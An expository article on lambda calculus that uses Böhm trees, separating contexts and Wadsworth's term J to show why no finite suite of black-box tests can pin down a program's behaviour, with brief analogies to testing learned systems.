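# Böhm trees and the limits of finite black-box testing of learned systems

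## Lambda terms, contexts and what a test observes

The lambda calculus is a small formal language in which every program is a function. Alonzo Church devised it in the 1930s, and logicians and computer scientists have since used it to work out when two programs behave alike. Their standard criterion, observational equivalence, involves putting each program inside the same larger program, running both, and comparing the results. People who test a learned system, such as a neural network trained on examples, do something similar with far fewer experiments. This leaves the question of which other systems would have passed the same tests.

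A black-box test records only what the system outputs, without examining its code or its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a network). A test suite is a finite set of inputs or surrounding programs, with a recorded observation for each. The class of candidates is the set of systems that the tester considers possible before testing. A suite fixes the behaviour if every candidate that passes it behaves the same everywhere else.

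How much a finite set of tests can establish depends on which class of systems the tester already knows the system belongs to. Suppose a system reads a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575 and answers yes or no, always the same way for the same number. If the tester rules nothing out, a thousand different tests leave 1,047,576 numbers untried. Each of those could get either answer, so 2^1,047,576 candidate systems are consistent with the results. If the tester knows in advance that the system answers no below some threshold and yes from there upward, two tests can be enough to determine its behaviour. A no at 699,999 and a yes at 700,000 show that the threshold is 700,000.

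### Functions as rules

Selinger (2008), in *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, contrasts two views of what a function is. On the extensional view, a function is a set of input-output pairs, and two functions are equal if they give the same output on every input. On the intensional view, a function is a rule for calculating, and different rules can produce the same pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* gives the example of "add one" and "add two, then subtract one". Comparing outputs cannot distinguish these rules, though measuring their running time might. The lambda calculus starts from rules, and observational equivalence is a way to compare them by their behaviour.

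Terms in the lambda calculus come in three forms. A variable is a letter such as x. An application, MN, is the function M applied to the argument N. An abstraction, λx.M, is the function that takes x and returns M. In the untyped version, any term can be applied to any term. The language has no built-in numbers or if-statements, because programmers can encode them as functions, and it can still compute everything a Turing machine can.

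MNP abbreviates (MN)P, and λxy.M abbreviates λx.λy.M, a function that takes its two arguments one at a time. The name of a bound variable does not matter, so λx.x and λy.y count as the same term. A variable that no λ binds is free, and a term without free variables is closed.

Computation consists of one rule, beta-reduction:

(λx.M)N → M[N/x]

The right-hand side is M with N in place of every free x. (If a λ inside M would accidentally bind a free variable of N, one renames the bound variable beforehand.) Paulson (2024), in *Introduction to the λ-calculus*, works through two short cases:

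(λz.zy)(λx.x) → (λx.x)y → y

(λx.xx)(yz) → (yz)(yz)

In the top line, the function λz.zy applies whatever it receives to y. It receives λx.x, which returns its argument unchanged, so the result is y. In the bottom line, the function uses its argument twice, so one copy of yz becomes two.

The term λx.x is the identity function, I for short. Since any term can be an argument, I can be its own argument, and II reduces to I. Selinger points out that an equation like this makes no sense in ordinary set theory, where a function cannot belong to its own domain. The same freedom allows programs that run forever. Apply λx.xx to itself and the result is the standard looping term, Ω:

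Ω = (λx.xx)(λx.xx) → (λx.xx)(λx.xx) → …

Each reduction step turns Ω back into Ω. A larger program that contains such a loop can still terminate. Let K = λxy.x, which returns its first argument and drops its second. Reducing K in KaΩ gives a, while repeatedly reducing Ω never ends. If a term has a normal form, meaning a form with nothing left to reduce, then always reducing the leftmost available place will find it.

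Eta-expansion rewrites a term M as λx.Mx, where x is not free in M. Given an argument N, the longer version reduces to MN, which is just what M would have produced. If one expands the inner x of I, the result is λx.λy.xy, and the two terms treat a pair of arguments as follows:

I z w → z w

(λx.λy.xy) z w → (λy.zy) w → z w

Both lines end with the same term, but the lower one takes one more step. Beta-reduction alone cannot turn either term into the other, since both are in normal form.

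### Terms that answer and terms that never do

A tester needs some sign that a run has produced a result. The obvious sign is a normal form, but terms without one cannot all be treated as equally meaningless. Kesner, Arrial and Guerrieri (2024) note in *Meaningfulness and Genericity in a Subsuming Framework* that any equational theory which equates all terms without a normal form equates every term with every other. Let F = λxy.y, which returns its second argument. The terms λx.xKΩ and λx.xFΩ both contain a loop that no reduction removes, so neither has a normal form. If they were equal, they would stay equal when applied to K. But the first would then give KKΩ → K and the second KFΩ → F, so K would equal F. Any terms a and b would then be equal, since a = Kab = Fab = b.

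The remedy is to ask for less than a finished result. A head normal form is a term of the shape

λx1…xn. y N1…Nm

where y is a variable, possibly one of the x's, and the N's can be any terms at all. The outermost shape is settled: further reduction can happen only inside the N's, so the number of leading λs, the variable y and the number of its arguments will never change. Any term not in this shape has a reducible place at its head, and head reduction keeps contracting that place. It involves no choices. Either it arrives at a head normal form or it goes on forever.

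Solvability makes the same distinction by what a term does when applied to arguments. A closed term is solvable if some finite list of arguments makes it reduce to I, and a term with free variables is solvable if binding them with λs gives a solvable closed term. Christopher Wadsworth showed in the 1970s that the solvable terms are exactly those that reach a head normal form, a result that Intrigila, Manzonetto and Polonsky (2018) take as their starting point in *Degrees of Extensionality in the Theory of Böhm Trees and Sallé's Conjecture*. *Sensible Intersection Type Theories* (2026) characterises the unsolvable terms as those whose head reduction is infinite.

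So a solvable term can have a loop in it. *Genericity Through Stratification* (2024) uses the example xΩ. Bind the x, and supply an argument that throws its own argument away:

(λx.xΩ)(λy.I) → (λy.I)Ω → I

The loop is removed before it runs. Adding arguments cannot remove Ω itself, because however many one adds, the head of ΩN1…Nk is still Ω, which keeps reducing to itself. *Extensional Taylor Expansion* (Blondeau-Patissier, Clairambault and Vaux Auclair, 2026) describes an unsolvable term as one whose structure the environment cannot probe.

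By the genericity theorem, if a larger program contains an unsolvable term and still reaches a normal form, it reaches the same normal form with any other term in that place. For example, KI applied to the term under test returns I whatever the term is. Such a program is worthless as a test because its result doesn't depend on the term, just as a software test is worthless if it still passes after someone deletes the function under test.

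### What a context can do

The larger programs in these experiments are contexts. Morris's MIT doctoral thesis, *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages* (1968), describes a context as an expression with a "hole" in it. C[ ] denotes a context, and C[M] denotes the term that results from putting M in the hole. M is inserted without renaming variables, so the context may bind M's free variables. For example, putting x in λx.[ ] gives λx.x.

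The context [ ]N supplies the input N, which is the case most like ordinary testing. Other contexts do more with the term, such as copying it. To illustrate with ordinary arithmetic, the squaring function and the function that always returns 25 agree on the input 5. The context (λf.f(f 5))[ ] makes two copies of the function it is given and passes the output of one copy to the other. Squaring then gives 625, and the constant function still gives 25. A tester who can choose a second input after seeing the first output could do the same by hand, calling the function on 5 and then on 25.

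An everyday counterpart is harder to find for the context (λf.ff)[ ], which applies the term in the hole to itself. Filling the hole with I gives II, which reduces to I, while filling it with λx.xx gives Ω. Both terms are already in normal form, so a tester who only ran them on their own would have seen an answer from each.

A context can also apply the term to one or more functions. For example, K and F return their first and second arguments, and the context [ ]IΩ distinguishes them: KIΩ reduces to I, while FIΩ reduces to Ω and does not terminate. When an argument is a program P, the term under test may call P many times or never, with arguments that the term constructs. The outcome then depends on how the term uses P, and a well-chosen P can let the tester observe a detail deep inside the term.

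If any context separates two closed terms, then so does some context of the form [ ]P1…Pk, where the P's are closed. This is the Context Lemma, which Intrigila and colleagues state for the two kinds of observation discussed below. For example, the self-applying context above separates I from λx.xx, but so does [ ](λx.xx), which gives λx.xx for I and Ω for λx.xx. In principle, then, the tester doesn't need to copy the term as long as the arguments may be arbitrary programs, though there are still infinitely many lists of arguments to try.

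### Observational equivalence

Two terms M and N are observationally equivalent if no context separates them, that is, if for every context C[ ], C[M] reaches a head normal form exactly when C[N] does.

One separating context is therefore enough to refute equivalence. The context [ ]IΩ shows that K and F differ, however many other contexts they agree in. Agreement in a million contexts does not prove equivalence, because infinitely many contexts remain untested. In practice, even refutation can be uncertain, since in [ ]IΩ K gives an answer and F runs forever, and a tester cannot tell by waiting whether a program is looping or just slow. No general procedure decides whether a term has a head normal form, so after a timeout the tester has to guess, or look for a context in which both terms finish with different answers.

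Proving equivalence takes more than a list of agreements, and Morris's thesis contains a good example of such a proof. Morris compares Ω with another looping term, YK, where Y is the term λf.(λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx)). Programmers use Y for recursion because YF equals F(YF) for every F. YK therefore equals K(YK), which reduces to λb.YK, a function that discards any argument and returns YK. Ω does not behave this way, and no reduction connects the two terms. Morris nevertheless shows that any context E that gives a normal form with Ω in its hole gives the same normal form with YK there.

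Suppose E[Ω] reaches a normal form by leftmost reduction. The leftmost reducible subterm is never a copy of Ω, because contracting it would give Ω again and the reduction would never end. So every step reduces the term around the copies of Ω, and the same steps can be taken with YK in their place. The final term has nothing left to reduce, so it contains no copy of Ω, and E[YK] reduces to the same term. A similar argument gives the converse.

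That argument covers every context at once because Morris looked inside Ω and knew that it reduces only to itself. A black-box tester does not know this and could not learn it by testing more contexts. Accattoli, Lancelot and colleagues (2024) call contextual equivalence a black-box principle and add that the quantifier over all contexts makes it hard to prove that two given terms are equivalent. Researchers have therefore looked for descriptions based on the terms' inner structure, such as Böhm trees, which record a term's successive head normal forms.

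Equivalence also depends on what the tester records. Morris recorded whether a term has a normal form. Wadsworth and Martin Hyland later recorded whether it has a head normal form, which is the version defined above. The two versions give different results for the identity I and a term J, which Wadsworth constructed to equal λx.λz.x(Jz). J is in effect an infinite eta-expansion of I. It reaches a head normal form immediately but has no normal form, so Morris's version distinguishes it from I even in the empty context, but no context separates them when the tester records only whether a term has a head normal form.

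A tester can also record more than an answer. Accattoli and colleagues count the steps in which term and context interact, and ignore the steps that either takes internally. A tester who records only answers cannot distinguish the eta-expanded identity λx.λy.xy from I, but one who also keeps this count can, because λx.λy.xy needs one more interaction when the context supplies two arguments. A tester of a learned system makes a similar choice when deciding whether to log a final label, the whole text of a reply, or the reply and the time it took.

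A lambda term's behaviour is defined over every context. The candidates are all the terms of a language with three forms and one rule, and the observation is whether a head normal form appears. For a deployed model, the tester has a finite suite of prompts, which supply text but can do little else that a context can. The record consists of the model's outputs, and usually nobody has written down the class of candidates.

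## Telling two numerals apart: Böhm trees and separating contexts

In the usual encoding of numbers as functions, which Church devised, the numeral for n applies a function n times:

c2 = λf.λx.f(f x)

c3 = λf.λx.f(f(f x))

Both terms are in normal form, so telling them apart requires a context in which they behave differently. In 1968 Corrado Böhm proved that such a context exists for any two normal forms that differ by more than eta-expansion, and his proof shows how to build it. The method uses a tree that represents each term's structure, now called the term's Böhm tree.

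### From head normal forms to trees

To draw the Böhm tree of a term, start by reducing the term at its head. If the reduction never ends, the whole tree is the single symbol ⊥ ("bottom"), which stands for a complete lack of information. If the reduction arrives at a head normal form

λx1…xn. y N1…Nm

then the root of the tree is λx1…xn.y, with m branches below it, one for each argument. Now treat N1 in the same way and hang its tree on the first branch, then do the same with N2, and so on. Henk Barendregt defined these trees in 1977. According to Intrigila and colleagues, Barendregt named them after Böhm because their structure comes out of the proof of Böhm's theorem.

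The identity I = λx.x is already a head normal form without arguments, so its tree is one node. Ω has no head normal form, so its tree is ⊥. The fixed-point combinator Y = λf.(λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx)) takes a little more work. Write W for λx.f(xx), so that Y is λf.WW. One head step gives

λf.WW → λf.f(WW)

which is a head normal form with head variable f and the single argument WW. That argument reduces to f(WW), so the next node is f, again with WW as its only argument. The branch never ends. The numerals are simpler, since they need no reduction at all:

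```
I        Ω        Y         c2          c3

λx.x     ⊥        λf.f      λf.λx.f     λf.λx.f
                   |           |           |
                   f           f           f
                   |           |           |
                   f           x           f
                   |                       |
                   ⋮                       x
```

Reducing a term does not change its tree, and terms that look different can also share a tree. Lancelot, Manzonetto and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Improvement*, recall that all fixed-point combinators have the same tree. For example, Turing's combinator Θ = (λu.λv.v(uuv))(λu.λv.v(uuv)) reduces to λv.v(Θv), so its tree is an endless chain of v's, the same as Y's apart from the variable name.

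A tree can also omit a variable that is always present in the term. Accattoli and colleagues give the example of a term H with Hz = λx.x(Hz). The variable z appears in Hz and in everything Hz reduces to, but each layer of the tree contains only an x, and z moves one layer further down. Since z never appears at any node, Hz and Hw have the same tree, and the theorems below imply that no context can tell them apart.

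### Separating c2 from c3

The trees of c2 and c3 agree at the root and at the node below it. At the third node c2 has x and c3 has f. A context that gets down to this node could report the difference, for instance by returning True for c2 and False for c3, where

True = λa.λb.a

False = λa.λb.b

(These are the terms K and F of the previous section.)

A context that begins [ ]AB puts A in place of f and B in place of x. To get from a node f down to its argument, the tester would like f to be I, since IN reduces to N. To stop at the third node and report False, the tester would like f to be Q = λx.False, which discards its argument. But A replaces every f at once, so it cannot be I at the first two nodes and Q at the third. Neither choice works by itself:

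c2 I B → I(I B) → … → B  and  c3 I B → I(I(I B)) → … → B

c2 Q B → Q(Q B) → False  and  c3 Q B → Q(Q(Q B)) → False

With I everywhere, evaluation runs past the difference. With Q everywhere, it stops at the root and never gets to the difference.

Böhm's solution is to replace f by a term that postpones the choice:

P = λy.λz.z y

P takes an argument y, then takes a further term z, and applies z to y. So P N I gives I N and then N, which moves one node down, while P N Q gives Q N and then False. If P stands at every f, the context can supply a separate instruction for each node in turn: I, I, then Q. In place of x the context puts X = λq.True, which discards whatever instruction reaches it and returns True. The complete context is [ ] P X I I Q. With c2 in the hole, it reduces as follows:

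```
c2 P X I I Q
→ (λx.P(P x)) X I I Q
→ P(P X) I I Q
→ (λz.z(P X)) I I Q
→ I(P X) I Q
→ P X I Q
→ (λz.z X) I Q
→ I X Q
→ X Q
→ True
```

With c3 there is one more P, so after the two I's have done their work a P is still at the head, and Q meets that P instead of X:

```
c3 P X I I Q
→ (λx.P(P(P x))) X I I Q
→ P(P(P X)) I I Q
→ (λz.z(P(P X))) I I Q
→ I(P(P X)) I Q
→ P(P X) I Q
→ (λz.z(P X)) I Q
→ I(P X) Q
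→ P X Q
→ (λz.z X) Q
→ Q X
→ False
```

True and False are both head normal forms, so a tester who records only whether an answer appears could not yet tell them apart. Adding the arguments I and Ω makes the difference observable, since the context [ ] P X I I Q I Ω reduces to I on c2 and loops on c3.

### What the same context does with c4 and c5

On larger numerals the run goes the same way as on c3, with more P's left over at the end:

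c4 P X I I Q → … → P(P X) Q → … → Q(P X) → False

c5 P X I I Q → … → P(P(P X)) Q → … → Q(P(P X)) → False

Each I moves evaluation down by one node, so Q always arrives at the third node. Q then discards its argument, which contains everything that distinguishes c3, c4 and c5, so the context gives False on every numeral from c3 upward.

Adding a third I gives the context [ ] P X I I I Q, which separates c3 from c4. It returns True on c3 and False on c4 and every larger numeral. With n copies of I, the context returns True on c_n and False on all of the infinitely many larger numerals.

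If the tester knows that the term is a Church numeral, True means that it is c2, since c0 gives I in this context, c1 gives λb.Q, and the rest give False. False means only that the number is at least three. If the term could be any lambda term, the tester learns little even from True. For example, λa.λb.λc.λd.λe.True ignores five arguments and returns True, but it does not represent the number two.

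The tester can also separate c2 from c3 without P. Let Not = λb.b False True, which swaps True and False. Applied to cn, the context [ ] Not True negates True n times, so it returns True for even numerals and False for odd ones. It examines each numeral's tree all the way down to x, so the depth it reaches has no fixed limit, though any run that ends uses only a finite part of the tree. This context distinguishes c3 from c4, which [ ] P X I I Q does not, but it can't separate two even numerals, such as c2 and c4, or two odd ones. The method with P works for any two different numerals.

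### Trees with several branches

In the numerals every node has at most one branch. When there are more, the context also has to choose which branch to follow, and the same variable may need to select a different argument at each place where it occurs. Accattoli and colleagues illustrate the problem with two terms, here called A and B:

A = λx.λy.x(xΩy)Ω

B = λx.λy.x(xyΩ)Ω

```
A      λx.λy.x           B      λx.λy.x
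        /   \                    /   \
       x     ⊥                  x     ⊥
      / \                      / \
     ⊥   y                    y   ⊥
```

The difference is on the second branch of the lower x, where A has y and B has ⊥. To get there, the upper x would have to select its first argument, as K does, and the lower x its second, as F does. So the context replaces x by a version of P for two arguments, T = λa.λb.λz.z a b, and then supplies K and F in that order. The y gets I:

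A T I K F → … → T(TΩI)Ω K F → … → TΩI F → … → FΩI → … → I

B T I K F → … → T(TIΩ)Ω K F → … → TIΩ F → … → FIΩ → … → Ω

The first line ends with an answer, and the second never ends. Terms such as P and T are called tuplers because they store their arguments as a tuple until they are given a selector.

Ben Lynn implements the general method as a short program in *Self-aware Computing*. The program goes down the trees of two normal forms together. If one node has fewer λs than its counterpart, the program eta-expands it until the numbers match. It then compares the nodes.

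If the head variables differ, the context can replace each with a function that discards its arguments and returns the desired answer. X and Q are such functions in the example with numerals. If both nodes have the same head variable and the same number of arguments, the program moves on to a pair of arguments that differ.

It can also happen that the head variables are the same and the numbers of arguments are not, as in λx.λy.x y and λx.λy.x y y. Then a function that returns the last of a fixed number of arguments shows the mismatch. Take E = λa.λb.λc.c and the context [ ] E I (λd.False) True:

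(λx.λy.x y) E I (λd.False) True → … → E I (λd.False) True → … → True

(λx.λy.x y y) E I (λd.False) True → … → E I I (λd.False) True → … → (λd.False) True → False

The extra I in the second line shifts everything by one place, so E returns λd.False instead of True.

Tuplers come in whenever a variable recurs along the path to the difference. Lynn found that they need some care. Consider the terms

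λx.λy.λz.x(y(x(y x)))

λx.λy.λz.x(y(x(y y)))

which differ only in the innermost variable. Both x and y recur on the way down, so both need tuplers. If the context uses P for both, x and y become the same thing, and so do the two terms. Nothing the context does afterwards can separate them. Lynn's program avoids this by using tuplers of different sizes for x and y.

### Böhm's theorem

A βη-normal form is a term that neither beta-reduction nor the removal of eta-expansions can simplify any further. As *Gems of Corrado Böhm* (2018) states the theorem of 1968, if M and N are closed terms with different βη-normal forms, then there is a term G such that

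GM = λx.λy.x  and  GN = λx.λy.y

G returns True on one of the two terms and False on the other. Filling the context [ ]P1…Pk with a term gives the same result as applying G = λm.m P1…Pk to that term. The tester can replace True and False with any two answers a and b by supplying them as two further arguments, since True then gives a and False gives b. Lynn notes that Böhm published the theorem only as a technical report and that Barendregt later gave a proof in a book.

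The theorem has to treat a term and its eta-expansion as equal. I and λx.λy.xy are different normal forms, but no G returns True on one and False on the other. The lambda calculus remains consistent if we add the law that a term equals its eta-expansion. If such a G existed, this law would make True equal False, and every term would then equal every other, as with K and F in the previous section, contradicting consistency.

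The same reasoning applies if we add the law c2 = c3. Putting both sides into [ ] P X I I Q gives True = False, which again makes all terms equal. *Abstract machines for dialogue games* (2007) states the general result that adding any new equation between terms with normal forms equates all pairs of terms.

Terms without a normal form can differ in a weaker way. The context [ ] I w separates I from λx.λy.xΩ, because I I w reduces to w while (λx.λy.xΩ) I w reduces to IΩ and then loops. But no context can make the two terms produce different normal forms, up to eta. If a context produces a normal form from λx.λy.xΩ, then by the genericity theorem it produces the same one when y replaces Ω, and λx.λy.xy is an eta-expansion of I. So the only evidence of a difference is that one run ends and the other does not, and no timeout can confirm that a run never ends.

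Böhm and his students extended the theorem from two terms to any finite number, so one context can return a different answer for each term. If the candidates are a finite list of known terms with different βη-normal forms, a single test is therefore enough to determine the behaviour, as long as the tester records which answer came out. A tester who records only whether a run gives an answer gets one of two results from each test, and so needs at least three tests to identify one term among eight.

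This construction requires the candidates' code, because the place where their trees differ determines how many I's or selectors the context needs. A black-box tester has one term whose code is hidden and may have no list of alternatives. Böhm's theorem guarantees that for each alternative normal form, some context separates it from the hidden term, but it does not identify which context to try first.

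### Which differences each observation can detect

The separations above show that contexts can detect a great deal of a Böhm tree. How much exactly depends on what the tester records, and the answer turns on eta-expansion. In a tree, eta-expansion changes a node λx1…xn.y into λx1…xn.λz.y and gives it one more branch, which holds z. The new z can be expanded in its turn, and this can go on forever, as it does in Wadsworth's term J:

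```
I         λx.λy.x y       J

λx.x      λx.λy.x         λx.λz0.x
             |                |
             y             λz1.z0
                              |
                           λz2.z1
                              |
                              ⋮
```

Three kinds of record lead to three notions of when trees count as equal:

| What the tester records in each context | Equivalent terms have trees that are | I and λx.λy.xy | I and J |
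|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a head normal form appears | equal up to possibly infinite eta-expansion | same | same |
| Whether a normal form appears | equal up to finite eta-expansion | same | different |
| Whether a head normal form appears, and after how many interactions | equal | different | different |

The top row is the theorem of Hyland and Wadsworth. In the form used in *Relational Graph Models at Work* (Breuvart, Manzonetto and Ruoppolo, 2018), two terms are observationally equivalent exactly when their Böhm trees can both be eta-expanded to the same tree, using possibly infinitely many expansions, each possibly infinite. According to *On the Characterization of Models of H* (Breuvart, 2016), Hyland and Wadsworth proved the underlying result independently in 1976, although the idea was already in Wadsworth's 1973 thesis. They were studying Dana Scott's model D∞, a mathematical structure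 in which each term denotes an element, and they showed that two terms denote the same element exactly when no context separates them.

By the theorem, two terms agree in every context, tried or untried, exactly when their trees differ at most by eta-expansion. If the trees differ by more than that, a version of Böhm's technique finds a context that separates the terms. Y and Turing's Θ have the same tree, so we know without testing that they are observationally equivalent. Comparing trees requires working them out from the code, though, and no algorithm can make the comparison for all pairs of terms. *The Lambda Calculus is Quantifiable* (2024) gives the problem as Π⁰₂-complete, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide it.

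In Morris's original version, in the middle row, the observation is whether a context gives a full normal form. Hyland showed in 1975 that the resulting equivalence corresponds to equality up to finite eta-expansion. "Finite" limits the depth of each expansion but not the number of expansions. Breuvart and colleagues illustrate this with two infinite lists. One has the identity at every position, and the other has the identity expanded once, then twice, then three times, and so on. Morris's observation cannot distinguish these lists, because each entry is only finitely expanded. It can distinguish the list of identities from a list in which every entry is J.

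The empty context separates I from J, but when a similar difference lies deep inside two larger terms, the tester needs a context that exposes it. Intrigila and colleagues refined Böhm's technique to show that if two closed terms agree on head normal forms in every context but not on normal forms, some list of arguments turns one of the terms into I and the other into an infinite eta-expansion of I.

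Intrigila and colleagues used this to settle a question about the strongest form of input-output testing. Under the ω-rule, M and N are equal whenever MP and NP are equal for every closed argument P. Sallé conjectured in 1979 that Böhm tree equality extended with the ω-rule would still distinguish some terms that Morris's observation identifies. They disproved the conjecture by showing that the two equivalences coincide.

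### Counting interactions

Observing whether a term reaches a head normal form, or a normal form, is not enough to distinguish all terms with different Böhm trees. I and λx.λy.xy have different trees, but any context that ends with an answer on one also does so on the other. Böhm's technique has the same limitation. The same variable may have two arguments in one place and five in another, and the context has to replace it with a single tupler large enough for both. A tupler that has not received all its arguments has λs of its own, which can hide the λs added by an eta-expansion.

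For a long time, the only known ways around this, several of which Accattoli and colleagues list, gave contexts abilities that ordinary lambda terms lack. In 1998, Mariangiola Dezani-Ciancaglini and coauthors added numerals, tests and a non-deterministic choice operator to the calculus. In 2023, Sakayori and Sangiorgi obtained Böhm tree equality by translating lambda terms into the π-calculus, a language for communicating processes. These results show that some richer environments can detect eta-expansions, but they left open whether ordinary contexts could do so if the tester observed them more closely.

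A theory of what terms mean has to respect beta-reduction, so it cannot distinguish terms by counting all the steps until a head normal form appears. This count would separate II from I, because II needs one step and I needs none, although they are two stages of the same computation.

Accattoli and colleagues therefore count only the steps in which the term under test interacts with its context. They paint every λ and every application in the term black, and those in the context white. Each reduction step involves one λ and one application. If their colours differ, the step is an interaction and counts as one; otherwise it is internal to the term or to the context and does not count. Each λ and application keeps its colour when it is copied or moved, so the count remains well defined even after the term and the context mix.

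Two terms are interaction equivalent if, in every context and for every number k, one reaches a head normal form after exactly k interactions whenever the other does. II and I are equivalent because the extra step in II is black on black. Y is also equivalent to a fixed-point combinator that needs more head steps to produce each layer of its tree, because the additional steps are all internal.

I and λx.λy.xy are not equivalent. Put each of them in the context [ ] z w, whose two applications are white:

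```
I z w
→ z w                      (interaction 1)

(λx.λy.x y) z w
→ (λy.z y) w               (interaction 1)
→ z w                      (interaction 2)
```

The difference grows if the context supplies its own function in place of z. In [ ] I w, where the I belongs to the context and is white, the black identity takes part in one interaction. It receives the white I and returns it, and the white application of that I to w is then internal to the context. The expanded version takes part in three interactions. It receives the white I, receives w, and then applies the white I to w with its own black application.

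In programming terms, λx.λy.xy is a wrapper that takes a function and passes each argument on to it. A wrapper that works correctly leaves the outputs unchanged, but an observer can detect it by counting the calls between the program and its surroundings.

The main theorem of Accattoli and colleagues is that two terms are interaction equivalent exactly when they have the same Böhm tree. To prove that different trees lead to different counts, they reuse the tuplers. Suppose two terms have the same head variable, but one applies it to k arguments and the other, because of eta-expansion, to k + m. A large white tupler in place of that variable absorbs all of these arguments, and each black application it meets is an interaction. The counts therefore differ by m, although termination alone would not distinguish the terms. For the other direction, they use a type system that tracks how often a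 term uses each argument, and show that terms with the same tree have the same types and the same counts. The proof also shows that all-white contexts are enough, so the contexts need only the abilities of ordinary lambda terms.

Accattoli and colleagues also considered a one-sided comparison, in which one term improves another if it gives an answer in every context where the other does, using no more interactions. They conjectured that this relation matches the comparison of Böhm trees up to eta-reduction (removing eta-expansions), and Lancelot and colleagues proved it in 2026. So the term I improves both λx.λy.xy and J, but neither improves I.

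## The identity function: why no finite set of contexts is enough

Böhm's theorem says that for each normal form that differs from I by more than eta-expansion, some context separates it from I, but this context may depend on the normal form. A tester who wants to confirm that a hidden term behaves like I has to rule out all the alternatives with one finite suite. If the tester records only whether a head normal form appears, no finite suite can do this, because for any finite list of contexts, some term gives the same results as I on the whole list and a different result in some other context.

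The proof takes a term that behaves exactly like I but has an infinite Böhm tree, and cuts the tree off at a depth the suite does not reach.

### A term that wraps its arguments forever

The term is Wadsworth's J, which one can write as

J = Y(λj.λx.λy.x(j y))

Since YF equals F(YF), J equals λx.λy.x(J y). Compare what I and J do with two arguments:

I a b → a b

J a b → a (J b)

J wraps b in another J before passing it to a. If a applies its argument to some c, the result is J b c, which reduces to b(J c), so c is now wrapped. The wrapping never finishes, but each use of an argument unfolds only one more layer.

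By the theorem of Hyland and Wadsworth, no context separates J from I when the tester records head normal forms. David and Nour (2009), in *A syntactical proof of the operational equivalence of two λ-terms*, prove this directly from the reductions. They put a new symbol H in the hole of the context and give it two possible rules:

H U1 U2 … Un → U1 U2 … Un (H stands for I)

H U1 U2 … Un → U1 (H U2) … Un (H stands for J)

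David and Nour then compare the two runs after erasing every H that has an argument. A step that uses either rule for H leaves the erased term unchanged. Two terms that match after erasure still match after each takes an ordinary head step. The runs could then differ only if J went on unwrapping forever without reaching an ordinary step, and they prove that this cannot happen. So both runs make the same ordinary steps, and either both reach a head normal form or neither does.

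### Cutting the tree off

An approximant of a Böhm tree is a finite tree made by cutting branches off and writing ⊥ in their place. The approximants of J are the trees of the following terms:

J0 = Ω

J(n+1) = λx.λy.x(Jn y)

```
J0     J1          J2          J3          J

⊥      λx.λz0.x    λx.λz0.x    λx.λz0.x    λx.λz0.x
          |           |           |           |
          ⊥         λz1.z0      λz1.z0      λz1.z0
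                      |           |           |
                      ⊥         λz2.z1      λz2.z1
                                  |           |
                                  ⊥         λz3.z2

|

⋮
```

Jn has the first n nodes of J's tree and then a loop. Every node of the tree has exactly one branch, so approximants can differ only in where the tree is cut, and the Jn are J's only approximants.

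Two general theorems, which Blondeau-Patissier and colleagues call syntactic approximation and syntactic continuity, connect a term to its approximants. By the approximation theorem, a term's Böhm tree is the least tree that extends all its finite approximants, so an infinite tree holds no information beyond its finite parts. By the continuity theorem, the approximants of C[M] depend only on C and the approximants of M. So if a single test C[M] reaches a head normal form, C[A] also reaches one for some finite approximant A of M (with Ω written for ⊥).

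For J, we can see why by counting unfoldings. We can treat J as a symbol that unfolds to λx.λy.x(J y) whenever it comes to the head. A run of C[J] that gives an answer has finitely many steps, so it unfolds J a finite number of times, say k. Suppose we put Jk in the hole instead. Each unfolding of a Jn leaves a J(n−1) behind, and the run makes only k unfoldings, so every copy that comes to the head still has a layer left. The run therefore gives an answer as before. The same holds for every Jn with n ≥ k, which has at least as many layers.

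The other half of the proof concerns contexts in which J gives no answer. The tree of Jn is the tree of J with a part replaced by ⊥. Breuvart cites the general result that if one term's tree is obtained from another's in this way, the first term gives an answer only in contexts where the second does. So in any context where J gives no answer, no Jn gives one either.

### Why every finite suite leaves a gap

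Any finite suite gives the same results on I and J, because the two are observationally equivalent. Let N be the largest number of unfoldings J needs in any of the suite's contexts where it gives an answer. Then JN gives an answer in exactly the same contexts of the suite as J, so it passes. But JN does not behave like I, because its tree contains a ⊥ that no eta-expansion of I has.

A small suite shows how the gap moves. The first four contexts below are the original suite, and the tester then adds the fifth.

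| Context | I | J1 | J2 | J3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| [ ] I | answer | none | answer | answer |
| (λf.ff)[ ] | answer | none | answer | answer |
| [ ] Ω | none | none | none | none |
| [ ] I I | answer | none | none | answer |

The original suite excludes J1 but not J2. The fifth context excludes J2, and J3 still passes.

The contexts [ ] I…I follow a simple pattern. With at least two copies of I, one copy removes one layer:

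J(n+1) I I → I(Jn I) → Jn I

With 99 copies of I, J100 therefore reduces to J2 I, and then

J2 I → λy.I(J1 y) → λy.J1 y → λy.λw.y(Ω w)

This is a head normal form, since the loop is inside an argument. With 100 copies, J100 reduces to J1 I, and then

J1 I → λy.I(Ω y) → λy.Ω y

Now Ω is at the head, so the run never ends. J100 therefore agrees with I on every context with 0 to 99 copies and differs from it at 100.

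A tester could skip ahead to a much larger number without writing a long program. The term c2 c2 c2 c2 equals the numeral c65536, because applying one numeral to another raises the second to the power of the first. The context

c2 c2 c2 c2 (λg.g I) [ ]

thus applies the hidden term to 65,536 copies of I. It exposes every Jn up to J65536, but J65537 passes. Nor are the truncations long programs, since Jn equals cn G Ω, where G = λj.λx.λy.x(j y).

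### Choosing the next test after seeing the last result

Real testers rarely fix their whole suite in advance. Suppose a tester chooses each context based on the earlier results and stops after finitely many. Some JN gives the same results as I in every context the tester uses on I. When the tester runs the procedure on JN, the first context is the same and gives the same result, so the second context is the same too, and so on to the end. The two records are identical, so the tester has to draw the same conclusion about both terms.

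Making random choices does not help the tester either. For each outcome of those choices, the record on I requires some number of layers N. If the procedure always stops, the probability that N exceeds n goes to zero as n grows. So for any such procedure there is a Jn, fixed before the random choices, that the procedure fails to distinguish from I with probability at least 99.9%.

A tester who kept adding copies of I forever, one at a time, would eventually reach a context that separates I from any given Jn. But at every stage, infinitely many truncations would still not be separated from I. The separating result is also a run that never ends, and no amount of waiting can confirm that a run will never end.

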